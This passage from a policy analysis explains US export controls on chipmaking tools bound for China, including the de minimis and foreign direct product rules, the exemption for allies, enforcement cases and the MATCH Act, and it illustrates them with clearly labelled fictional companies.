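If the result is above the threshold, the item is subject to the EAR. There are three thresholds:

- 25 per cent for most destinations, including China.
- 10 per cent for a few embargoed countries, such as Iran and North Korea.
- 0 per cent for certain goods, where any amount of the specified content is enough.

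Suppose Hanul Systems, a fictional Korean company, sells a $10 million deposition tool that contains $1.5 million of controlled American parts, or 15 per cent of the price. Under the ordinary thresholds, the de minimis rule would not make a sale to China subject to the EAR, but it would make a sale to Iran subject to them. If the tool is one of the advanced types that the United States controls countrywide, the threshold for China drops to zero if it contains any American chip listed on the Commerce Control List, even a $20 chip that makes up 0.0002 per cent of the price.

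The share also depends on the tool's price. If the tool sold for $5 million, the same parts would make up 30 per cent of its price, and it would be subject to the EAR even under the ordinary threshold. Hanul can't lower the share by buying the parts cheaply from a sister company, because the rule uses fair market values.

The narrow definition of controlled content limits the rule much more than the thresholds do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* exclude American parts that could go to the destination without a licence. Exporters must ignore the Entity List and the end-use controls when deciding whether a part would need one. So if Hanul adds a $600,000 American power generator that is an EAR99 item, the controlled share for a sale to China stays at 15 per cent, even if the buyer is SMIC, to which the American manufacturer could not ship the same generator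 without a licence. A foreign toolmaker could sell SMIC a machine full of American EAR99 parts and still report a controlled share of zero.

The calculation also leaves out the technology used to design or produce the tool. If Hanul had built its machine from Korean parts using American blueprints, the US content would be zero. The foreign direct product rule covers that case.

### How a product was made and where it is going

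A direct product is the immediate result of using a technology or software. Under the rule, a product is subject to the EAR only if it meets two tests, one for the kind of product and how the company made it, and the other for its destination, user or use.

A product can meet the manufacturing test in several ways:

1. It is the direct product of specified US technology or software, as Hanul's machine would be if it came from controlled American blueprints.
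2. It comes from a factory that uses essential equipment which is itself a direct product of US technology or software. A chip that TSMC makes with an Applied Materials machine meets the test in this way.
3. It contains something from such a factory, such as a chip. This applies only to chipmaking tools and some of their parts.

The second way is very broad because the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) now defines a "major component" of a factory as any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. A single American inspection machine, whatever its value, can therefore bring a factory's whole output within the manufacturing test, even if every other machine is Japanese.

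The destination test is usually met only if the seller knows where the goods are going. Knowledge has the same broad meaning here as in the end-use control on advanced plants, so a seller cannot avoid the test by ignoring warning signs.

The foreign direct product rule is a family of rules, each pairing a different set of goods with a different set of buyers. In August 2026 there were 13, including versions for Russia, Iran and satellite parts. The oldest, from 1959, is fairly narrow. It covers only products that are under national-security controls and come from US technology sensitive enough to require a written assurance from the recipient, as a chart in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) shows.

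A product that meets both tests may still be exempt from the licence requirement.

### From Huawei's chips to chipmaking tools

The foreign direct product rule became important to the chip trade in 2020. The United States had put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but TSMC kept making Huawei's chips because they came from Taiwan and contained little controlled American content. In May 2020, BIS extended the rule to chips that Huawei designed and foundries made with American equipment. Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed.

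The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap in August 2020. Its *Foreign Direct Product Rules* explains that the rule now covers items made directly from specified US technology or software, or made in a plant that uses equipment based on it. The rule applies whenever Huawei is a party to the sale or the item will go into something that Huawei makes or orders. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in mid-September. Huawei's revenue fell by 29 per cent in 2021, although it had also sold its Honor phone business.

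The Huawei rule is tied to "footnote 1", a label on some companies' Entity List entries that identifies which version of the rule applies. BIS has since used other footnotes. The table lists the versions that matter most for AI chips.

| Rule and date | Foreign-made goods | Destination, user or use |
|---|---|---|
| Footnote 1, 2020 | Almost any goods that meet the manufacturing test | Huawei and its listed affiliates |
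| Advanced computing rule, October 2022 | AI chips and computers that contain them; also HBM since December 2024 | China at first, then more countries in 2023 and the whole world in 2025 |
| Supercomputer rule, October 2022 | Almost any goods that meet the manufacturing test | Use in a supercomputer in China or Macau |
| Footnote 4, October 2022 | Almost any goods that meet the manufacturing test | Named Chinese supercomputing organisations |
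| Tool rule, December 2024 | Advanced tools under US countrywide control | Anyone in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country |
| Footnote 5, December 2024 | A longer list of tools and tool parts | Named companies; later also any plant in these countries that makes advanced logic or DRAM chips |

According to Cleary Trade Watch, the AI Diffusion Rule extended the advanced computing rule to the whole world in January 2025. That worldwide scope was still in the regulations in August 2026. Every version of the rule covers China.

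The Huawei rule's test depends on how a factory made the product itself. The two rules of December 2024 went further by also covering a foreign tool because of a chip inside it. For example, a Korean etching machine could consist entirely of Korean parts except for one controller chip made in Taiwan with an American deposition tool, and that chip would be enough to meet the manufacturing test.

Hanul could hardly trace the production history of every chip in its machine, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a presumption that applies if a tool on the relevant list contains at least one chip. The exporter must treat the chip as a red flag that the tool meets the test and resolve it before shipping. BIS said supply-chain data showed that American tools were very common in chip factories. McGuire calls the control "nearly impossible" to design around because a toolmaker would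 have to remove US technology from its entire chip supply chain.

The later extension of footnote 5 also covers some subsidiaries that BIS has not listed. A new SMIC plant that makes advanced logic chips now falls within the rule even if the Entity List does not name it, provided the seller knows what the plant makes. An unlisted plant that makes only flash memory is not covered.

### The exemption for allies

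The tool rules could have stopped most Dutch and Japanese sales to China's advanced plants, but BIS exempted 33 countries. They include Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, the United Kingdom and most of the European Union. BIS explained that these governments belong to international export control groups and have the authority to control important tools themselves. They are exempt even if they have not adopted the same controls as the United States. Other countries can gain an exemption from the countrywide tool rule only by adopting equivalent controls.

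CSIS points out that South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not among the 33, although all five matter to the tool industry. South Korea is a particular concern because its companies could replace American suppliers of some deposition tools.

For tools under countrywide control, the exemption depends on where the exporter is located and who owns it. ASML can ship a machine from the Netherlands to China without a US licence, but a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands would need one. ASML's Taiwanese subsidiary would also need a licence to send the same machine to China. According to CSIS, this reduces the incentive for Dutch and Japanese companies to move production abroad to avoid their own governments' controls.

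The footnote 5 rule also depends on where a company is headquartered. Under the December 2024 text, an American company shipping from Malaysia needs a licence for everything on the longer list of tools. A Japanese company shipping from Malaysia needs one only for a narrower class of tools, which includes older DUV immersion machines. Sellers shipping from South Korea need a licence only for that narrower class, and only if South Korea has no equivalent control. American toolmakers therefore have some reason to complain that the rule is stricter on them than on their competitors.

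The exemption removes the licence requirement for the countrywide tools but leaves them subject to the EAR. The United States could therefore end the exemption without proving anything new about how Dutch or Japanese companies make their machines.

### Four products put to the tests

Suppose the Dutch company ASML sells a DUV immersion scanner for $60 million, with a $5 million light source that Cymer makes in California. Even if the whole light source counts as controlled content, its share is 8.3 per cent, well below the 25 per cent threshold. But the scanner meets the manufacturing test because it contains chips made with American equipment. If it is one of the newest models, the countrywide tool rule covers its sale to any Chinese buyer. If it is an older model such as the NXT:1980i, the footnote 5 rule covers its sale to an advanced plant. However, if ASML ships the scanner from the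 Netherlands, the exemption applies and only Dutch law requires a licence.

US law could once have stopped this sale in another way. The de minimis threshold is zero for machines of the NXT:1980i class that will make advanced logic chips, but this provision stops applying if the exporting country puts the machine on its own control list. The Netherlands did that on 9 September 2024, so the provision no longer affects Dutch exports of the machine, even if the Dutch government approves every sale.

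An American item shipped on its own stays subject to the EAR wherever it goes. The de minimis calculation can exempt it only when it is part of a larger foreign product. ASML may therefore need a US licence to send a spare Cymer light source from the Netherlands to a plant in China, depending on how the part is classified and which plant receives it. As a result, the United States has more control over repairs with American parts than over the sale of the complete machine.

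A Japanese packaging film meets neither the de minimis test nor the manufacturing test if it contains no American materials and the factory uses no American technology, software or equipment. The Japanese company could then sell it directly to Huawei without a US licence. BIS could not change this by adding the film to the Commerce Control List, because a listing applies only to goods already subject to the EAR.

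The result could change if the factory relied on a qualifying American test instrument. The footnote 1 rule covers almost any kind of product, so film for Huawei could then need a licence. The rule could also apply to film sold to a substrate maker, but only if the film company knew that the finished substrate was for Huawei. The footnote 5 rule would not apply to the film, because it covers only tools and their parts. Whether US law reaches Japanese packaging materials therefore depends on the equipment in each factory, and little public information is available about that equipment.

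SK Hynix makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in South Korea, and a stack may contain no American parts. But its factories depend on American chipmaking tools, and the advanced computing rule covers HBM. A sale to China meets the rule's destination test, so SK Hynix needs a licence. The exemption for 33 countries does not apply to this rule, and South Korea is not one of the 33.

Ordinary DRAM from the same factory falls outside the advanced computing rule, even though SK Hynix makes it with the same American tools. The company would still need a licence under the footnote 1 rule to sell that DRAM to Huawei, but not to most Chinese makers of phones and computers. The use of American equipment therefore gives the United States a legal basis for controlling nearly every chip in the world, but BIS has so far used it only for certain products and customers.

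**A Chinese tool with a foreign controller chip.** Suppose a Chinese company builds an etching machine in Beijing, with a controller chip from Taiwan, and sells it to SMIC. The chip is enough to meet the manufacturing test, and the sale meets the destination test, so on paper the company needs US government permission. CSIS notes that in 2024 even a tool with only Chinese-made chips would have been covered, because Chinese chip factories also used American equipment. It also says the United States does not expect Chinese companies in China to comply.

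The rule is also of limited use against this machine because it doesn't restrict the controller chip itself. Footnote 5 covers tools and tool parts on a specific list, which doesn't include ordinary controller chips. Unless another rule applies, the Taiwanese supplier can sell the chip to the toolmaker. The finished machine is then subject to US law because it contains the chip, but its owner will probably ignore that law.

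China could also weaken the legal claim over time. McGuire assumes that every tool needs an advanced chip when he argues that toolmakers cannot avoid the rule. But many industrial controllers work well with chips from old production processes, and he estimates that a plant with only Chinese tools could probably make 90 nm chips. If such a plant supplied all the chips in a Chinese tool, the tool might no longer meet the manufacturing test. This would matter little for sales inside China, where the United States cannot enforce the rule anyway.

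### Ways to extend the rules

Ending the exemption for allies would have the largest immediate effect. McGuire proposes to suspend it for all 33 countries and restore it for each one that fully matches US controls. If a country would not or could not match them, the United States could apply its own rule only to the sales that the country still allowed. He compares this with the 2022 controls on Russia, when the United States exempted partners that imposed similar restrictions. The MATCH Act uses the same rules to enforce its deadline for allies.

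The comparison with Russia helps explain the method, but it doesn't help predict whether the method would work with China. Most European governments already wanted to restrict trade with Russia after it invaded Ukraine, and Russia was a small market for advanced tools. China is a very large one, so the toolmakers' governments have much more reason to resist.

Ending the exemption would also leave most components uncovered, because the rules apply only to listed goods sold to certain buyers. McGuire therefore wants to give every Chinese toolmaker a footnote 5 label. Japanese and European companies would then need a US licence to sell them the tool parts on the list. This would not cover unlisted goods, such as the controller chip. To stop the supply of general-purpose chips, motors or valves, BIS would have to add them to the list or use a broader rule such as footnote 1.

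A second option is to lower the content threshold. If BIS cut the threshold for China from 25 to 10 per cent, Hanul's $10 million tool, with its 15 per cent of controlled American content, would become subject to the EAR. But the change would also give foreign manufacturers a reason to replace American parts, and Hanul could get below 10 per cent by replacing just over $500,000 worth. A threshold of zero would be harder to avoid, and officials would no longer have to check the percentage.

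However, a lower threshold would add little for tools that the foreign direct product rules already cover because of the chips inside them. It would be more useful for products without chips, such as an optical assembly with American coatings or sensors. The $600,000 EAR99 generator would not count even under a zero threshold, because ordinary American parts bound for China are not controlled content. To include it, BIS would have to change the definition of controlled content as well as the threshold.

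BIS could also add goods to the foreign direct product rules, such as substrates for AI accelerators or more of the components that Chinese toolmakers buy. This works only if the manufacturer relies on US technology or equipment. BIS can be confident of that for chip factories, where American tools are everywhere, but it would first have to find out how far factories for substrates, lenses and ceramic parts depend on them. It could start with individual companies, because the regulations allow it to notify a company directly that particular foreign-made goods are subject to the EAR under one of these rules.

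The Affiliates Rule would extend the existing rules to more buyers without changing the list of goods. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) explains that if a foreign direct product rule applies to one of a company's listed owners, it also applies to the company, even if that owner has the smaller stake. If an ordinary listed company owned 45 per cent of a plant and a company with a footnote 5 label owned 5 per cent, their combined stake would reach the 50 per cent threshold, and the footnote 5 rule would cover the plant. This provision is already written but has no effect during the suspension.

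The United States could instead restrict the American parts that foreign toolmakers buy. Cymer or an American maker of generators would need a licence to supply ASML or Tokyo Electron, and BIS could approve the sale on condition that the part didn't go into a tool for China. This option would have the strongest legal basis, because the goods are American and leave from the United States. It would not depend on how a chip inside the machine was made. It would also give the United States some leverage, since it could stop the next delivery if a foreign company broke the condition.

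Such a restriction would work only while foreign toolmakers need the American part, so it would be weak for any component that a Japanese supplier could replace. It would also add paperwork to sales to allies, even when those sales have nothing to do with China. It would therefore make more sense as a backup for a few essential components with no good substitute than as a general control.

### What enforcement has achieved

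The clearest enforcement case concerns Seagate, an American-run company that makes hard drives, mostly in Asia. After BIS expanded the Huawei rule in August 2020, Seagate's two main competitors stopped supplying Huawei, but Seagate continued. BIS alleged that by September 2021 Seagate had sold Huawei more than 7.4 million drives, worth about $1.1 billion, without a licence. The drives were made abroad, but BIS said Seagate had made them with essential equipment based on controlled US technology. In April 2023, Seagate agreed to pay $300 million, then the largest penalty BIS had imposed without other agencies.

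The Seagate case shows that BIS can apply the rule to products other than chips and obtain a large payment for sales between foreign countries. But the sales went on for about a year, and the penalty was far below the legal maximum. If the maximum was twice the value of the sales, or $2.2 billion, Seagate paid about 14 per cent of it. Applied Materials paid the full maximum in 2026 for its shipments through South Korea. Seagate said it had believed its sales were legal, and because it settled, no court decided whether BIS had interpreted the rule correctly.

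The Huawei rule has had mixed results. It ended TSMC's open sales to Huawei within weeks of the August 2020 change, which is strong evidence that a large foreign company that depends on American tools will obey a US rule. But in October 2024, the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made die in a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator. TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order appeared to match the die. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. In April 2025, Reuters reported that a US investigation could lead to a penalty of $1 billion or more for TSMC.

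If Fedasiuk and Torres are right that most of Huawei's 2025 accelerators used stockpiled TSMC silicon, hidden orders offset much of the rule's effect on AI chips. The manufacturing test worked as intended, since nobody doubted that TSMC used American equipment. The destination test was the weak point because TSMC did not identify the real customer in time. A wider foreign direct product rule would not fix this, but the presumption in the January 2025 foundry rule addresses it more directly.

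### What BIS can prove and whom it can punish

To prove a violation, BIS may need records from several companies in several countries. For Hanul's etching machine, BIS would have to show that the machine was on the list, that a chip inside it came from a factory with American equipment, and that Hanul knew enough about the buyer. The red flag for chips makes the second point easier to prove because it puts the burden on Hanul to investigate. Suppliers can sign a model certificate stating that their goods would be subject to the EAR if they went to certain destinations or users. The certificate is voluntary, and a company that relies on one must still make its own checks.

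BIS has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, according to CSIS. It therefore relies mainly on companies to check their own sales. This works best with large suppliers that employ export lawyers and have a lot to lose. A small distributor that buys used tools in Taiwan and resells them in China may be harder to find, and may have no American assets for the government to seize.

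American investigators also can't search a factory in the Netherlands or Malaysia on their own authority. Under the regulations, they are to respect the host country's laws as far as possible. An export licence from either the US or the Netherlands doesn't excuse a company from the other country's requirements. If the exemption ended, ASML could have Dutch permission to sell a machine and still face a US penalty for shipping it. Allied governments object to this overlap on legal grounds, and they could make it harder for BIS to obtain evidence.

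The main threat against a foreign company is the loss of American supplies. BIS can add the company to the Entity List or issue a denial order, and either step generally forbids others to supply it with goods subject to the EAR. This could hurt ASML or Tokyo Electron far more than a fine, because their advanced tools depend on some American components. Most large Chinese toolmakers are already on the Entity List, so the United States has little left to threaten them with. An extended foreign direct product rule would therefore mainly change what American and allied companies sell to China, and do little to stop Chinese toolmakers from selling to Chinese plants.

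## The MATCH Act and its deadline for allies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can already end the exemption for allies or widen the foreign direct product rules, but it is not required to. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would give allied governments a fixed number of days to match US controls on chipmaking tools and components. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to extend US controls to the goods that their companies sell to China.

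### From a House bill to the defence package

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 2 April 2026 with ten co-sponsors, five from each party. Senators from both parties introduced a companion bill six days later. Baumgartner then rewrote the House bill for a Foreign Affairs Committee meeting as the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's tracking page, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026), which lists 19 Republican and 9 Democratic co-sponsors.

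Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Baumgartner's amendment to do this, dated 16 June, is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). In July the House passed its defence bill, mostly along party lines, while the Senate's was stalled (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026). That month, several sources expected the Senate's bill to include the MATCH Act, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The Chinese embassy objected to "inserting negative content about China" (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

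Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved the bill on 3 December. He was the last leader whose approval it needed. Eastland wrote the next day that negotiators could release the defence package within days. Both chambers would still have to pass it.

Negotiators had not yet published the final wording, so the June amendment is the best guide to it. Eastland's sources said the bill had changed little, but Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were circulating revised language in November. The final details may therefore differ from the amendment.

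### The timetable

The deadlines in the June amendment run from enactment. The dates below are illustrative and would apply if the president signed the defence bill on 20 December 2026.

| Day | Date | Required step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 December 2026 | US officials start asking allies to adopt matching controls |
| 90 | 20 March 2027 | Agencies finish the first yearly review of chokepoint tools, components and plants |
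| 120 | 19 April 2027 | Agencies report to Congress on the talks and name the allies that have not matched |
| 180 | 18 June 2027 | Agencies send Congress their first yearly report on the listed items and plants |
| 240 | 17 August 2027 | Commerce tightens its rules on American goods; agencies certify that all allies have matched, or name those that have not |
| 300 | 16 October 2027 | Latest date for the decision on allies if Commerce uses its one waiver |
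| Five years | 20 December 2031 | The act expires |

To match US policy, an ally must restrict every chokepoint item countrywide and require a licence, under a presumption of denial, for nearly anything its companies send to the Chinese plants the act covers. Other controls also count if they have "the same practical effect".

An "allied supplier country" is any country outside the countries of concern that makes a chokepoint tool or component. That would almost certainly include the Netherlands, Japan, and Germany, which makes ASML's lenses. The agencies can certify success only if every such country has matched US controls. If one fell short, the agencies would name only that country, and the others would not face the consequences.

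For the named countries, the Secretary of Commerce must take three steps:

1. Apply countrywide controls to chokepoint items exported from those countries.
2. Require a licence for servicing at the covered Chinese plants.
3. Prohibit exports from those countries to the same plants, for nearly all kinds of goods.

The third step is stricter on its face than the presumption of denial the ally was asked to adopt, which allows some sales. Commerce can choose its legal method, such as ending the allies' exemption, restricting the use of American components in tools bound for China, or using General Prohibition 10. BIS must also write to the heads of affected companies about the new rules and the penalties.

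The deadline is not entirely firm, because the agencies must certify or name countries by day 240, but the amendment gives no separate date by which Commerce must then extend its controls. The day-180 report also comes too early. The agencies must certify in it that all the relevant exports need a US or allied licence, two months before anyone has to impose those requirements. The mismatch is probably a drafting error, because the April bill's deadline was day 150 and Baumgartner moved it without moving the report.

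Commerce can postpone the decision on allies once, by up to 60 days, if at least one ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching. The delay does not apply to the tighter rules on American goods, so American toolmakers could face stricter rules than their foreign competitors for two months. They could object by citing another clause, under which nothing in the act directs officials to adopt controls that allies do not match in practice.

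If an ally adopts matching controls after the deadline, the agencies may lift the US controls on its goods, but they do not have to. If the ally then weakens its rules or applies them too leniently, the agencies must restore the US controls within 60 days of finding that it has done so. A government could therefore adopt the required law and still face US controls because of the licences it grants.

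### Which tools and components count

A tool or component is a chokepoint item if the agencies find that no country of concern makes it "in high volume and with capabilities comparable to" American and allied products. The countries of concern are China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the State Department can add others under US arms embargoes. The June amendment does not define high volume or comparable capabilities, but the agencies must explain how they will judge both.

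Whether a type of tool counts as a chokepoint item depends largely on which product the Chinese version is compared with. The April bill and the committee version used the global market leader's product. Suppose a Chinese etching tool performs as well as a Korean one but not as well as Lam's best. That type of tool would still be a chokepoint item under the earlier wording, but it might not be under the June wording, because the Chinese tool is comparable to one that an ally sells.

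The list covers some tools regardless of what China can make, including everything in entries 3B001 and 3B002 of the Commerce Control List as they stood on 1 January 2026. The amendment also adds DUV immersion lithography machines by citing part of a third entry, 3B993, without applying that entry's limit on overlay, the precision with which a machine aligns successive layers. This would close the gap that let Chinese plants switch to ASML's older NXT:1980i after the Dutch government restricted newer models.

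The agencies must also assess six kinds of component: electrostatic chucks, DUV light sources, and certain radio-frequency generators, matching networks, optics and lasers. None is automatically a chokepoint item, but the amendment puts the burden of proof on officials who want to leave one uncontrolled. They must explain why and certify that the US government has no information indicating that it qualifies. That would be hard to certify for lithography optics, where China's weakness is well known. It could also be hard for generators, since a single intelligence report that Chinese models fail in heavy use might rule it out.

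Designating DUV light sources would also require Cymer and Gigaphoton to get a licence, under a presumption of denial, to send lasers to China, except for sales to existing foreign-owned plants. The April bill left unclear whether those shipments could continue.

### Which goods and plants count

At the plants that the act covers, the controls extend well beyond chipmaking tools to every "applicable item". This means anything that is or can be made subject to the EAR. The June amendment gives three examples of foreign-made goods:

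- Direct products of US technology or software, or goods from plants that use equipment based on it.
- Goods with any controlled US content above zero.
- Goods containing a chip that was presumably designed or made with US technology, software or equipment.

Because American tools are so common in chip factories, the third example could cover almost any electronic product, from a vacuum pump to an office printer. The current footnote 5 rule also depends on a chip inside the product, but it covers only listed tools and tool parts.

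The amendment covers three groups of plants, which it calls key semiconductor manufacturing facilities. The first is any plant in a country of concern that makes advanced-node chips. The second is any facility of SMIC or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, if the company was under US end-user or end-use restrictions on 1 January 2026. The amendment identifies these companies by citing a 2022 defence law. It also cites the January 2025 rule that revised the definition of advanced DRAM, probably to ensure that CXMT is included.

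The third group is all facilities of any toolmaker whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a country of concern. This group could matter more for components than the list of six. A Chinese toolmaker can currently buy ordinary controller chips from Taiwan unless some other rule applies. Under the amendment, a chip made with American equipment would be an applicable item, and Taiwan would have to restrict its sale to the toolmaker or face a US prohibition. This holds only if Taiwan makes at least one chokepoint tool or component, because a country that makes none is not an allied supplier and the agencies could not name it.

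The act exempts plants that exist when it becomes law, as long as they remain foreign-owned and foreign-operated. Samsung's flash memory plant in Xi'an, SK Hynix's DRAM plant in Wuxi and TSMC's plant in Nanjing should all qualify, although existing BIS rules would still apply to them. A new foreign-owned plant would not qualify, nor would any of these three if it were sold to a Chinese company. It is unclear whether a large extension to an existing plant would count as part of that plant.

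Suppose Lin River, the fictional chipmaker in Wuxi, makes only 28 nm chips, has no link to the named companies, and orders an NXT:1980i from ASML. At present the sale needs only a Dutch licence. If the Netherlands missed the deadline, the sale would also need a US licence under a presumption of denial, whatever chips Lin River made. Lin River could still buy a Japanese vacuum pump with a controller chip, unless the agencies had designated such pumps as chokepoint items. If it started making 7 nm chips, the controls would cover the pump too.

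### Servicing

The amendment defines servicing to include repair, calibration, training, software updates and remote troubleshooting. Companies would need a licence to service any applicable item at a covered plant, or a chokepoint tool anywhere in China except at existing foreign-owned plants. ASML would therefore need a licence to maintain Lin River's immersion machines even while the plant made only 28 nm chips.

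By 20 April, Baumgartner's committee version had already replaced the servicing ban with a licence requirement, a change Eastland presents as a small win for toolmakers. Only the April bill required officials to deny the licences.

How much the change helps toolmakers depends on how officials would judge applications, which the June amendment leaves unclear. The main provision requires a licence but sets no policy for granting it. However, the agencies must certify in their yearly report that servicing applications face "the same standard", a phrase that comes directly after a clause about the presumption of denial for exports. If the phrase refers to that presumption, toolmakers have gained little. If it only means that the United States and its allies must judge servicing alike, BIS could approve routine maintenance.

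### How the bill changed

The table compares the three House texts with what Eastland reported about the final one.

| Provision | April bill | Committee version | June amendment | Final text, as reported on 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days | A negotiating period; length not reported |
| Waiver | Once, up to 90 days | Once, up to 60 days | Once, up to 60 days | Not reported |
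| Named chipmakers | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei and Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC | Not reported |
| Chinese toolmakers | All | All | All | Not reported |
| Etching tools | Cryogenic and through-silicon-via tools named | Neither named; covered if in 3B001, already under a countrywide presumption of denial, or added by review | Neither named; covered if in 3B001 or added by review | Not reported |
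| Servicing at covered plants | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Expiry | Five years | Five years | Five years | Not reported |

The new 240-day deadline is as long as the old 150-day deadline plus its full 90-day waiver. The June amendment also makes the waiver easier for Commerce to use. The committee version required the State, Defense and Energy Departments to agree, while under the June text the Secretary of Commerce need only coordinate with them.

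Cryogenic etching cools the wafer far below freezing so that a tool can cut very deep, narrow holes, mainly for flash memory. Tom's Hardware reports that an amendment removed the blanket ban on these tools. The agencies could still restrict the tools after a review, but only if they showed that China has no comparable tool in volume.

The April bill was also much stricter about corporate links. It covered any plant that a listed company had ever owned, and any company that had a joint venture or research agreement with a listed company. Tom's Hardware argued that a subsidiary founded in 2027 would be covered automatically. Its coverage is less certain under the June amendment, because the subsidiary could argue that it was not under US restrictions on 1 January 2026. It would still be covered if it made advanced-node chips, but the status of a new SMIC plant that claimed to make 28 nm chips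 could be disputed.

### Packaging tools and materials

The June amendment covers some tools for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but barely covers packaging materials. The etching tools for through-silicon vias that BIS restricted in December 2024 are on the list from the start because they belong to entry 3B001, but bonders, grinders and moulding machines are not. The agencies could add these machines if the machines count as chipmaking equipment and pass the chokepoint test, and HBM bonders might well pass that test.

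Build-up film and glass cloth cannot be chokepoint items because they are neither tools nor components of tools. The April bill mentioned "materials", but only those that already needed a countrywide licence, and BIS has no such control aimed at packaging materials. Later versions of the bill dropped the word "materials".

Materials could still be applicable items if they contained controlled US content or came from a factory that used qualifying American equipment. An allied supplier might then have to stop selling them to CXMT, which stacks its own HBM. But a Chinese company that only packages finished chips is not a covered plant unless it belongs to one of the named chipmakers or to a toolmaker. It could keep buying Japanese film and package Huawei accelerators.

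### Why write the controls into law

The sponsors want a statute partly because the executive branch has been willing to loosen controls or trade them away. The administration approved H200 sales to China and suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a trade truce. ChinaTalk notes that BIS updated its controls every year from 2022 to 2024, then stopped making substantive changes to the controls on chipmaking tools. Bill Huizenga, the Republican chairman of the House subcommittee on export controls, told Broadband Breakfast that China was exploiting access to American and allied tools to modernise its military.

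A statutory deadline could also help American diplomats. ChinaTalk writes that in the past the United States tightened its own rules first and gave the Netherlands and Japan time to follow. An allied government has good reason to wait if it expects the next trade deal to remove a US demand, but less reason if the president cannot change the deadline.

All three House texts expire after five years, and officials would keep a good deal of discretion until then, so ChinaTalk goes too far in calling the resulting controls "almost immutable". Officials would decide which components pass the chokepoint test and which allied rules have the same practical effect as American ones. They could also grant licences despite the presumption of denial, whereas the April bill required them to refuse. This discretion matters because BIS has approved many licences to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates.

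It would also be hard to make an unwilling administration meet the deadline. The amendment adopts a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that exempts export control decisions from the usual law on rulemaking and court review, so a toolmaker could not easily challenge the new controls in court, and a supporter of the act could not easily sue Commerce for failing to impose them. Congress would have to rely on hearings and its control of budgets. Democrats, who take over both chambers in January 2027, have promised to investigate chip exports. But the agencies may submit their certifications confidentially, so the public might not learn which allies had fallen short.

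The administration would have the least room to avoid the controls on DUV immersion machines and the tools in 3B001, because Congress would have put them on the list. The main technical objection to the act is that controls written into law are harder to correct, and BIS has often had to correct its rules, including its entry on tungsten deposition and its definition of advanced DRAM. If the act had fixed the tungsten entry in law, BIS could not have narrowed it without Congress.

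The yearly reviews only partly solve this problem. They can add items and remove ones that earlier reviews added, but they can't remove anything from the fixed list. If a Chinese company began mass-producing a good immersion machine in 2028, the United States would still have to restrict foreign ones until the act expired, and ASML would lose sales for little gain. The act also fixes the definition of an advanced-node chip as it stood on 1 January 2026. If BIS later widened its own definition to cover a new kind of memory, plants making that memory would not automatically come under the act.

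The MATCH Act would also prevent a president from suspending its controls as part of a truce with China, the way the Affiliates Rule was suspended. The act's sponsors see this as a reason to pass it, but it would leave the United States with less to offer the next time China restricts mineral exports.

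## Whether upstream controls slow China or speed up its own suppliers

ASML opposes the MATCH Act partly because it thinks the act would help Chinese toolmakers. In October 2026 its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said that limits on immersion machines "might slow down China" but would not stop it from building its own equipment, according to The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*. He added that the act would push Beijing to work faster. A month later the chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that customers who are refused a technology altogether stop relying on it and develop their own, according to Guancha's *Lithography Giant* (2026, in Chinese).

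ASML would lose sales under the act, so it has a financial interest in this argument. Some researchers with no such interest agree with it, but others who have studied the same companies do not.

### The two arguments

The argument that controls speed China up has four steps:

1. Left to themselves, Chinese plants prefer foreign tools, because a worse tool ruins wafers.
2. Controls make foreign supply unavailable or unreliable, so the plants buy Chinese tools even when they are inferior.
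3. These sales give Chinese toolmakers money and experience in real factories, which they use to improve.
4. In time the Chinese tools become good enough to replace the foreign ones, and the controls lose their effect.

The opposing argument also has four:

1. China decided to replace foreign suppliers long before the controls and would have continued without them.
2. Foreign tools, parts and training help it do so, because Chinese engineers can learn from them and copy them.
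3. Continued sales would therefore not keep China dependent. They would give it more chips now and better tools later.
4. Restriction costs China time and adds little to an effort that is already close to its limit.

An upstream control could reduce China's output of AI chips for several years and still leave it with a stronger tool industry afterwards. Suppose that without a new control, China would buy 90 foreign immersion lithography machines a year and start mass-producing its own in 2032. Suppose a control from 2027 cut off those purchases but led China to start production in 2030, making 30 machines that year and 60 the next. By the end of 2031, China would have added 90 machines instead of 450. The numbers are invented, but they show that starting production two years earlier need not make up for the lost imports. The disadvantage for the United States would come later, when China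 no longer needed ASML's machines and withholding them would have no effect.

### What China planned and what its plants bought

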